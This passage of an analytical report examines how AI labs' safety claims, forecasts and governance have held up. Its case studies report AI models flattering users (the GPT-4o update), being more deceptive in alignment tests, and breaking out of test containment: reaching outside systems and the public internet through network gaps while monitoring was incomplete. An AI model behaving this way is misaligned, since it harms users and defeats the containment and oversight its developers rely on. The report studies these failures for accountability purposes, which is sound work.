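Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, but AI companies don't yet make structured claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers haven't settled how to measure the danger, so a trusted reviewer can only offer another opaque judgment. METR's work at Anthropic partly supports her. METR and the company's researchers looked at the same evidence on the speed of research, and both were still very unsure how to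 interpret it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though several of them work for organizations that do such assessments, including METR. They propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A reviewer's agreement that the risk is low therefore deserves more weight if the reviewer inspected the systems than if they only read a report about them.

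Even a limited outside check can lead a company to examine itself more closely. Anthropic, for example, found the overlooked transcripts that revealed its fourth hacking incident while assembling material to share with METR.

### What OpenAI's directors were told

Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. On *The TED AI Show* in May 2024, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked.

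Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that, in late 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. If this account is right, the board received a firm but false answer, and a single request for documents exposed it. Asking for evidence is a different kind of pressure from asking for reassurance, which a board will usually get.

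Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied for OpenAI. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety or security did not drive the old board's decision to fire Altman. That conclusion doesn't address whether the directors had received accurate information about safety, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the directors who removed Altman, testified under oath in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. He confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had relied too readily on secondhand knowledge. His testimony is good evidence that the directors distrusted Altman,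 but much weaker evidence about any particular safety claim.

### Who can question a safety claim now

The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI safety committee that twice asked for a delay. Under a restructuring that OpenAI agreed to with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, and its own directors choose their successors.

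At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new trustees after consulting the company. The trust and the board normally receive a risk report only after management has judged it adequate, so a director with doubts has to reopen a question that management considers closed. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full, unredacted audit reports, which would give directors information that doesn't depend on management. Under Connecticut's new law, directors will also receive employees' warnings.

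None of this helps with a problem the company hasn't noticed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, and raised its rating of that danger. During those eleven months, even a perfectly candid executive would have given the board false reassurance.

### The Nimrod safety case

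The best-documented example of a safety argument written to satisfy a requirement comes from military aviation. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after midair refueling, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. He found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that the people responsible for it had wasted that opportunity.

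BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. It presented the work as complete with more than 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately not drawn the ministry's attention to this. The ministry's project team did not look closely enough to find out. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading the reports.

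Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a conclusion have little reason to examine the argument for it, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reasons to feel safe.

The ministry demanded a finished document, and everyone involved could provide one without lying about any test result. An AI lab that must produce a safety case before each release faces a similar temptation, especially if its staff are already confident in the model. The lab also has far less experience to support that confidence, since a new model has a record of only weeks or months. An independent reviewer is useful only if they do the reading, which can be extensive. For a trial review of Anthropic's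 February report, the biosecurity group SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and got answers to more than 70 questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. It then largely agreed with the company, including on its "considerable uncertainty" about new weapons.

### When the answer was no

Labs sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to find these results acceptable. It also paused some of its training that autumn.

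This delay is strong evidence that labs don't always persuade themselves to release a model. But the test results were apparently bad, so it is weaker evidence of how labs act when results are unclear and pressure could have the most influence. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to a critic, listing choices that he says cost the company a good deal, such as strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

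### Staff who disagree with the official wording

The researcher Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a company spokesperson's reply that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Both could be true, because the strongest safeguards in an industry can still be too weak. The reply is hard to disprove because it doesn't commit Anthropic to any level of safety.

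Anthropic's Evan Hubinger supported Coxon in public but stressed that the risk from current models remained low, which matches the company's risk report. The staff who have spoken out mostly object to the company's direction and speed. Their statements contradict the tone of its public relations more than its findings about today's models.

Hubinger's views also offer a rare chance to compare private and public statements. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), published in November 2025, is an essay he adapted from a document he had written for colleagues about a month earlier. He considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. He has said much the same since then to colleagues and outsiders, which supports the explanation that people at the labs mean what they say. But he chose what to publish, and an employee who is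 free to speak in his own name faces less pressure than a lawyer drafting a prospectus.

### The missing evidence of pressure

There is almost no direct public evidence that a board or an investor has asked an AI lab to sound surer than it was. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead, but he was talking about the pace of development, not the wording of safety claims. The "distortive pressure" that the leader of Anthropic's policy rewrite described came from the company's own rules. The best evidence about boards suggests the opposite, since Toner asked for proof and Kolter's committee asked for more time.

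Anthropic made one firm statement to Congress, which has power over the company. It wrote that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this claim, and Amodei conceded that the matter "could have been handled better". It is unclear from the letter alone whether anyone in Congress had demanded a simple explanation or Anthropic had volunteered one.

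Some existing records could show whether demands for certainty changed how labs described risk. Successive drafts of a risk report would show who removed a "probably" and when. Board minutes would show whether directors asked "how do you know?" or "can we say it's safe?", and the questions fund managers put to Anthropic before it sold shares would show whether they cared about the risk at all. Labs keep nearly all of this private, although Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records. The public may see the SEC's questions sooner, because the agency normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after it finishes reviewing a prospectus. Those letters should eventually show whether the SEC asked Anthropic to be more definite about the dangers it described.

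## Dated forecasts: how labs' public timelines have turned out

METR agreed that Anthropic's July 2026 models posed a low risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. How long that reassurance lasts depends on how soon stronger models arrive. Lab leaders often forecast this in public, and anyone can later check a dated forecast against what happened.

Three of the ten forecasts in the table come from Dario Amodei's March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Sam Altman made two on an OpenAI livestream in October 2025, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and one on his personal blog, quoted in Time. Elon Musk, whose company xAI built the Grok chatbot, made three. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans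 by next year*, reported the earliest, NDTV reported the next, and Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, reproduces the latest. The last forecast is Amodei's warning of September 2026, as Ortutay paraphrased it.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Occasion | Precision | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Interview with the head of Norway's wealth fund | A date, but no test of "smarter" | Missed |
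| Altman, January 2025 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | Personal blog | No date | Nothing to score yet |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Think tank event | A window and a number, but not whose code | Late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In two to four years, models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | Same event | A window, with 70% to 80% confidence | Open until March 2029 |
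| Amodei, March 2025 | On models that give unskilled people serious help with biological weapons: "We may actually hit that this year" | Same event | A year, with "may" | Anthropic could not rule it out two months later |
| Altman, October 2025 | By September 2026, "an intern-level AI research assistant" is "plausible" | Livestream | A month, but no test | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| Altman, October 2025 | By March 2028, "a legitimate AI researcher" is also plausible | Same livestream | A month, but no test | Open |
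| Musk, January 2026 | Possibly "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year" | Davos panel with the head of BlackRock | Two dates, but no test | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI able to do "anything digital" at a "superhuman level by the end of next year" | Post on X | A date and a broad range of tasks | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Six to 12 months later, AI could be able to direct many agents in seizing the whole internet | Public warning | A window, with "could" | Open until September 2027 |

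The table shows how some well-known forecasts turned out. Reporters repeat bold forecasts more often than dull ones, so these are not a fair sample and can't show how often lab leaders are right.

The forecast about biological weapons held up best and was the most relevant to safety. Two months later, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the threshold. The forecast correctly predicted what the company would have to do, but its claim about the danger itself remains unproven. Amodei had also told the audience that "there's no way to be sure" what a model can do before release.

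Altman's statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI) expressed great confidence but is almost impossible to score as a forecast. OpenAI has defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Altman claimed to know how to build such a system but didn't say when it would exist, so a long wait wouldn't prove him wrong. Two weeks later he told excited fans to lower their expectations, according to Fortune (2025). By October he considered the term AGI "hugely overloaded", as TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports, and preferred the goal of an automated AI researcher, which OpenAI would define itself.

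### Who decides that a goal is met

OpenAI's forecast of an AI "research intern" shows why a forecast's definition matters as much as its date. In October 2025, Altman gave a deadline but didn't specify how long a task the system should be able to complete or how often it should succeed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the intern as a system that would significantly speed up human research, according to The Decoder. On the livestream, OpenAI warned that it might be "completely wrong" about its dates.

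People at the company could already have declared success in July 2026. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That comparison is a natural test of the word "intern", but it depends on one person's opinion of a product his employer sells.

On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, defined the term, measured the results and judged them.

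OpenAI's published evidence supports a weaker claim better than the definition. The company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of their own, but this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates had generally risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days".

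OpenAI's figures for October allow another check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI missed its goal if an intern should be able to finish half a day's work alone more often than not. But OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so by that definition the company may well have met it.

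OpenAI has already reworded its goal for March 2028. In October 2025, Altman wanted a "true automated AI researcher" by then. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as a retreat from full automation and leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. By September, OpenAI was again reporting strong progress toward an automated AI researcher, but one working under human supervision.

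If AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people do the rest, OpenAI will have met the June version of the goal and missed the October one. An outside judge could decide whether OpenAI met the goal if the company chose one version now and specified the tasks, the required success rate and how much help people may give.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, has tried to get the terms of forecasts fixed in advance. In late 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up ten sample challenges to show how far AI would get by the end of 2027. Marcus also twice offered to bet Elon Musk a million dollars, which would have required them to agree beforehand on what counted as winning, but Musk did not reply.

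### The 90% forecast, read strictly and loosely

Amodei's forecast about code has a number and a deadline, but it is hard to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant or what counts as code. In late October 2025, about a month after the six months ran out, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to work out whether the forecast had come true. Its analysis, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, draws on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

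| What counts as "the code" | AI's share around October 2025 | Verdict on "three to six months" |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software, at any company | No estimate, but a harder test than Anthropic alone | Almost certainly missed |
| Code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects | About 50% | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that ran once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Close, and perhaps met |
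| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Met |

Redwood Research prefers the second reading, because people discussing how much code a programmer has written usually mean merged code. On that reading, the forecast was wrong when it fell due. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 prospectus that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged code, the share passed 90% between seven and 18 months after the forecast, so Amodei was between one month and a year late. Redwood Research had expected it to take nine to 15 months.

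Amodei was less accurate about his forecasting record than about the technology. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first answer. Redwood Research blames Amodei more than the journalists, because he had an incentive to imply that he had been right and did not clearly correct the record. It trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards more, which more people check for errors.

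The press also made one of Amodei's forecasts firmer than it was. He had added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. Fortune (2025) quoted him accurately in its article, but the photo caption turned "may" into a flat prediction for "this time next year". The caption's version had proved wrong by March 2026, but his original statement can't be wrong because "may" allows for any outcome.

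Even if the forecast of 90% AI-written code had been correct, an investor who took it to mean that engineers would do ten times as much work would have been far off. Redwood Research guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive at a company where it wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code of little value. METR's later estimate that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast is consistent with this guess, since Claude was by then writing nearly all the code.

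Redwood Research also worried that its criticism might discourage lab leaders from making specific predictions. The worry is reasonable, since stricter checking can push a lab toward vague statements. Its answer is to praise executives who make checkable forecasts and admit their misses.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Musk's forecasts have stayed between one and two years ahead. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, just under 21 months away. In the same interview he gave a looser deadline of "within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). In August 2026 he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, 16 months away. His deadline had moved back 24 months in the almost 29 months between the two forecasts.

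Marcus treats Musk's two forecasts as one with a new date, which is slightly unfair because the newer one covers only digital work. But the older one clearly failed on any broad meaning of "smarter". Cheddar reports that in 2023 Musk predicted AGI by 2029. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, his oldest forecast will have been more accurate than all the later ones he made with more information.

AI did move quickly in the direction Musk described. In October 2026 Ortutay wrote of systems that solve problems beyond human capacity. A forecast like Musk's can get dates wrong and still be more accurate than the view that nothing much will happen. But dates matter to people who have to act. A regulator who expects dangerous models in 2025 and sees them arrive in 2027 may have rushed out weak rules and may take the next warning less seriously.

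Amodei allowed a similar margin in *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview published in 2026, when he judged that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast of the next decade, but for a forecast of three to six months, even a year would cover almost any miss, including the whole delay at Anthropic.

Skeptics have made mistakes in the other direction, sometimes with as much confidence. In October 2025 TechRadar's reviewer wrote that no AI research intern would be useful enough to help people do their jobs until AI was 100% accurate. Ten months later the typical OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, although the agents still made many mistakes. Staff at an AI company have unusual reasons to use its product, but the prediction didn't allow for people checking and correcting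 a helper that is often wrong.

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a skeptical argument can become outdated. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The first result didn't prove that AI was decades from doing remote work, because a single low score doesn't measure how fast agents are improving.

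The index also bears on the boldest of Amodei's March 2025 forecasts, that models would have Nobel-level intelligence and be able to do any remote work that people do. This looked far-fetched for 2027, the earliest year he gave, when the best score was 2.5%. It looks possible now that the best score is 41.3%, but the top model still falls short of a professional on most projects, and freelance jobs are only part of remote work. The score roughly doubled every three months over that year, but it can't keep up that pace for long, because a little more than one further doubling would take it past 100%.

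### Comparing labs with independent forecasters

Amodei gave the only probability in the table, 70% to 80%, and added that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me". With a probability, listeners could judge how surprised to be if he was wrong, which they can't do from words like "plausible" and "probably".

A single result is weak evidence about the skill of a forecaster who gives probabilities. Redwood Research reads Amodei's "three to six months" as about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of the code within six months. A calibrated forecaster would miss 35% of such forecasts. One way to compare two forecasters is to take the probability each gave to what happened, and award the one with the higher probability one bit for every factor of two between them. Redwood Research thinks it would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. On the six-month question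 alone, this means it would have given the forecast at least a 70% chance of failing, twice the 35% that Amodei's words implied. Somebody certain of failure would have won by only about 1.5 bits (log₂(1/0.35) ≈ 1.5).

Independent forecasts for the bigger milestones tend to be later. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Redwood Research's post gave a median of early 2032 for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company.

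If Amodei's 75% (the middle of his range) and Erdil's 20% were about the same event, Amodei would win by 1.9 bits if it happened (log₂(0.75/0.20)), and Erdil would win by 1.7 bits if it didn't (log₂(0.80/0.25)). Either result would be decent evidence about which of them understood AI progress better, and much stronger evidence than the forecast about code provided.

Erdil and Amodei described different events. Erdil's requires AI to beat every human expert, while Amodei's requires it to match Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and the deadlines differ by a few months. Some of the gap between 75% and 20% may therefore come from the definitions. The rest is probably real disagreement, but it doesn't prove that Amodei is overconfident. He sees unreleased models and internal data, while independent forecasters have less to gain from fast progress. The outcome of the Remote Labor Index is another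 reason not to assume that the later date is the more careful one.

OpenAI's goal for 2028 may not conflict with the independent forecasts. Altman called an AI researcher by March 2028 "plausible". Redwood Research, whose median forecast was four years later, also considered full automation before 2029 plausible. That word could describe a 20% chance or a 70% chance, so the two could agree completely or differ by 50 percentage points. If OpenAI published a probability, readers could compare the forecasts and more easily hold the company to its own.

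### Forecasts and fundraising

If demand from investors makes lab leaders overclaim, forecasts should become bolder or more precise when a company needs money. Several in the table fit this prediction. Musk gave his April 2024 forecast to Nicolai Tangen, whose fund was one of Tesla's largest investors, and his January 2026 forecast beside Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025), OpenAI announced its research goals on the day it finished a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. It also had a $1.4 trillion computing plan to promote, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Amodei's warning about the internet came a month before Anthropic filed to sell shares.

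The table can't show that fundraising caused any of this. AI labs raise money so often that many forecasts will fall near a funding round by chance. If a lab raised money every six months, and "near" meant within two months on either side, four of every six months would count, and about two-thirds of randomly timed forecasts would fall near a round.

Precision doesn't follow the pattern either. The most exact forecasts, which gave a percentage of code and a probability, came from the think tank event, where the host asked mainly about jobs, security and competition with China. The forecasts Musk made alongside investors had dates but no other numbers. This comparison is also weak, because investors could read the think tank transcript and anyone could watch Musk.

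Amodei's September warning could also help or hurt the company. It might attract investors, since a company close to building something that powerful could be worth a great deal, but it might equally alarm them or invite regulation. A company that wanted only to protect itself in court would have discouraged such a forecast just before an offering, because the safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover offerings.

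A real test would need every dated forecast that each leader made over several years, including the cautious ones that nobody repeated. Researchers could ask people who didn't know the dates to rate each forecast's boldness and precision, then compare the forecasts a speaker made in the weeks before a funding round with those the same speaker made at other times. They would also have to account for new models, because labs often raise money just after a technical success, which gives leaders a reason unrelated to fundraising to expect faster progress. Hayward and Fitza could make this kind of adjustment for earnings because they had thousands of forecasts of the same quantity, whereas lab leaders forecast a different quantity almost every time they speak.

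## Cases in which stated confidence proved misplaced

Unlike a forecast with a deadline, a safety assurance rarely has a date when it can be checked, so the public usually learns that it was wrong only after something has gone wrong. Four episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic are documented well enough to compare what the company said with what it knew.

Judging whether a lab's stated confidence was misplaced requires a dated statement, an interpretation of how confident it was, an account of what the lab knew at the time, and a record of what happened. The hardest part is deciding whether the lab could have foreseen the problem or just had bad luck. A lab that puts a risk at 5% may have made no mistake even if the bad outcome occurs, whereas calling the same risk zero is a mistake even if nothing happens.

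Cases picked because they went wrong can't show how often labs are wrong. A perfectly calibrated lab that made 200 claims at 95% confidence would still be wrong about ten times, and a critic could fill a long article with those ten. Hindsight also makes a tester's doubts look prescient after an update fails, though testers may have had the same doubts about a dozen updates that turned out fine. Cases are more useful for showing how a lab came to discount a warning.

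### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and negative emotions, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

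This case only partly meets the test, because OpenAI had not publicly claimed that the update was safe. It expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it. The misplaced confidence was in the decision to release the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that decision in unusual detail.

Before OpenAI released the model update, its standard tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

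The good test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. It then judged the new model partly by whether users liked it. People often like flattery, so a model that had learned to flatter them would do better on that test.

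OpenAI could have foreseen the general problem and tested for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. It is less clear that the testers' unease should have stopped the release, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers were uneasy about updates that caused no trouble.

OpenAI's account does not connect the decision to investors, the board or a regulator. The company wanted to please users, and any link between that aim and its investors is an inference. The case shows that a lab can overrate numerical evidence without outside pressure, since a percentage is easier to defend in a meeting than an impression. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

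### Altman's claim about mental health

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The company had made ChatGPT more cautious after reports that some users had harmed themselves or others. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes the post, in which Altman also promised more permissive content for adults.

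OpenAI had reasons for caution. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, points out that it was only a little over a month into a 120-day plan to protect users in crisis. The parents of a teenager who had killed himself were already suing the company (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

"Mitigate" can mean anything from slightly reducing a problem to nearly ending it. "Safely" is a stronger word, and Altman gave no figures to support it.

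On October 27, OpenAI published an estimate that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures measure how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. A test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm was more directly relevant. The updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

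The test supports "mitigate" in the sense of "reduce". It gives much less support to "safely", because the model still fell short in 9% of the test conversations. These were deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably lower, but a bad answer to someone planning suicide can't be undone.

In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides and delusions. They mostly concerned events before Altman's post, when the restrictions and new tools were not yet in place. They show how serious the problem had been but are little evidence of whether he was right that it had improved, though they are often treated as proof that he was wrong. The list of posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page shows that the company was still announcing new protections for teenagers in October 2026, which is compatible with either view.

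Altman's mistake was therefore more about confidence than direction. He could have avoided it by writing that the new tools had reduced bad responses in tests and that OpenAI would relax the restrictions gradually while watching for harm. He softened the message soon afterward by clarifying that the company would remain cautious about users' mental health, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again*.

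The evidence of outside pressure is circumstantial. Axios noted that looser rules could help OpenAI sell subscriptions, which investors would welcome. California's governor was introducing rules for chatbots that same week, and OpenAI was completing a restructuring that needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general. All of these audiences had reason to want assurance that the problem was under control. But Altman was addressing users who found ChatGPT too restrictive, and no public record shows that an investor or official asked him for that assurance.

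### Tests that were supposed to keep models contained

Containment means keeping a model inside the systems its developer has set aside for it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic found the four break-ins described earlier. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Three labs had similar trouble within weeks, so bad luck at one company is unlikely to explain it.

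In December 2025, OpenAI listed limits on outgoing network traffic and "comprehensive monitoring" among its defenses, according to a summary posted by the blog nestingbuddy (2025). Its *Preparedness Framework* also required safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reached the Critical level. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools and had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. "Comprehensive" was therefore too strong, at least for readers who took it to include research.

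The August post also described what OpenAI had done since the attack. It had paused one type of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It had also designed new network controls so that a single compromised component would not be enough to give a model internet access.

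Thirty-three days later, on September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet anyway. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

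The August post is not clearly wrong, because it described what OpenAI had designed the controls to do, and OpenAI was still installing some of them. The safety case is a better example of misplaced confidence because it treated containment as a fact, which is what Manski calls incredible certitude. OpenAI may have been unlucky to miss that particular gap, but two months after the Hugging Face attack it had good reason to expect one. A better safety case would have estimated the chance that the barrier would fail and worked out what the model could do if it did.

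OpenAI's condition for restarting was also hard to check. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI listed some of the work it would do first, including fixing the gap and attacking its own defenses to test them, but did not say what result would make it confident enough. Its warning that it would probably have to pause again was a more useful admission of uncertainty.

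Anthropic's earlier statements are harder to fault. Its first safety framework, from 2023, listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the dangers of merely possessing a powerful model. But the containment measures were mostly meant to stop people from stealing the model, a risk Anthropic had planned for in much more detail. In the break-ins of 2026, Claude instead reached other organizations' systems from inside a test.

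In August 2026 Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had already reported break-ins by then. METR later agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so this confidence hasn't clearly proved misplaced. But METR also had doubts about the company's monitoring, which Anthropic's argument relies on to detect when safeguards fail.

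The best evidence linking misplaced confidence to a powerful audience is the firm explanation of the break-ins that Anthropic gave Congress. OpenAI also had a document for regulators, its governance framework, but the company's failed assumption was in a safety case, and there is no public evidence that a regulator had asked for that assumption. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down. The Next Web reports that both companies were heading for the stock market, which might have pushed them the other way. Either pressure could have affected what the companies said, but the only evidence that it did is the timing.

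### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that a rival's dangerous model would make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

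The British government had urged labs to adopt policies of this kind. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. Of the four cases, this one shows the clearest link between a firm statement and a government, although encouraging a commitment isn't necessarily the same as demanding certainty.

Anthropic had said from the start that the policy would change. In October 2024 it reworded its promise, saying it would not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels", a phrase that leaves more room for judgment. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Such an argument can include new evidence, but it is harder for outsiders to tell when it has failed. By May 2025,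 Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in circumstances that depend on its competitors. The table compares what the two policies require when Anthropic cannot show that its safeguards are good enough for such a model.

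| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a comparable model | Pause or delay | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence that all the leading ones have contained the risk | Pause or delay | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
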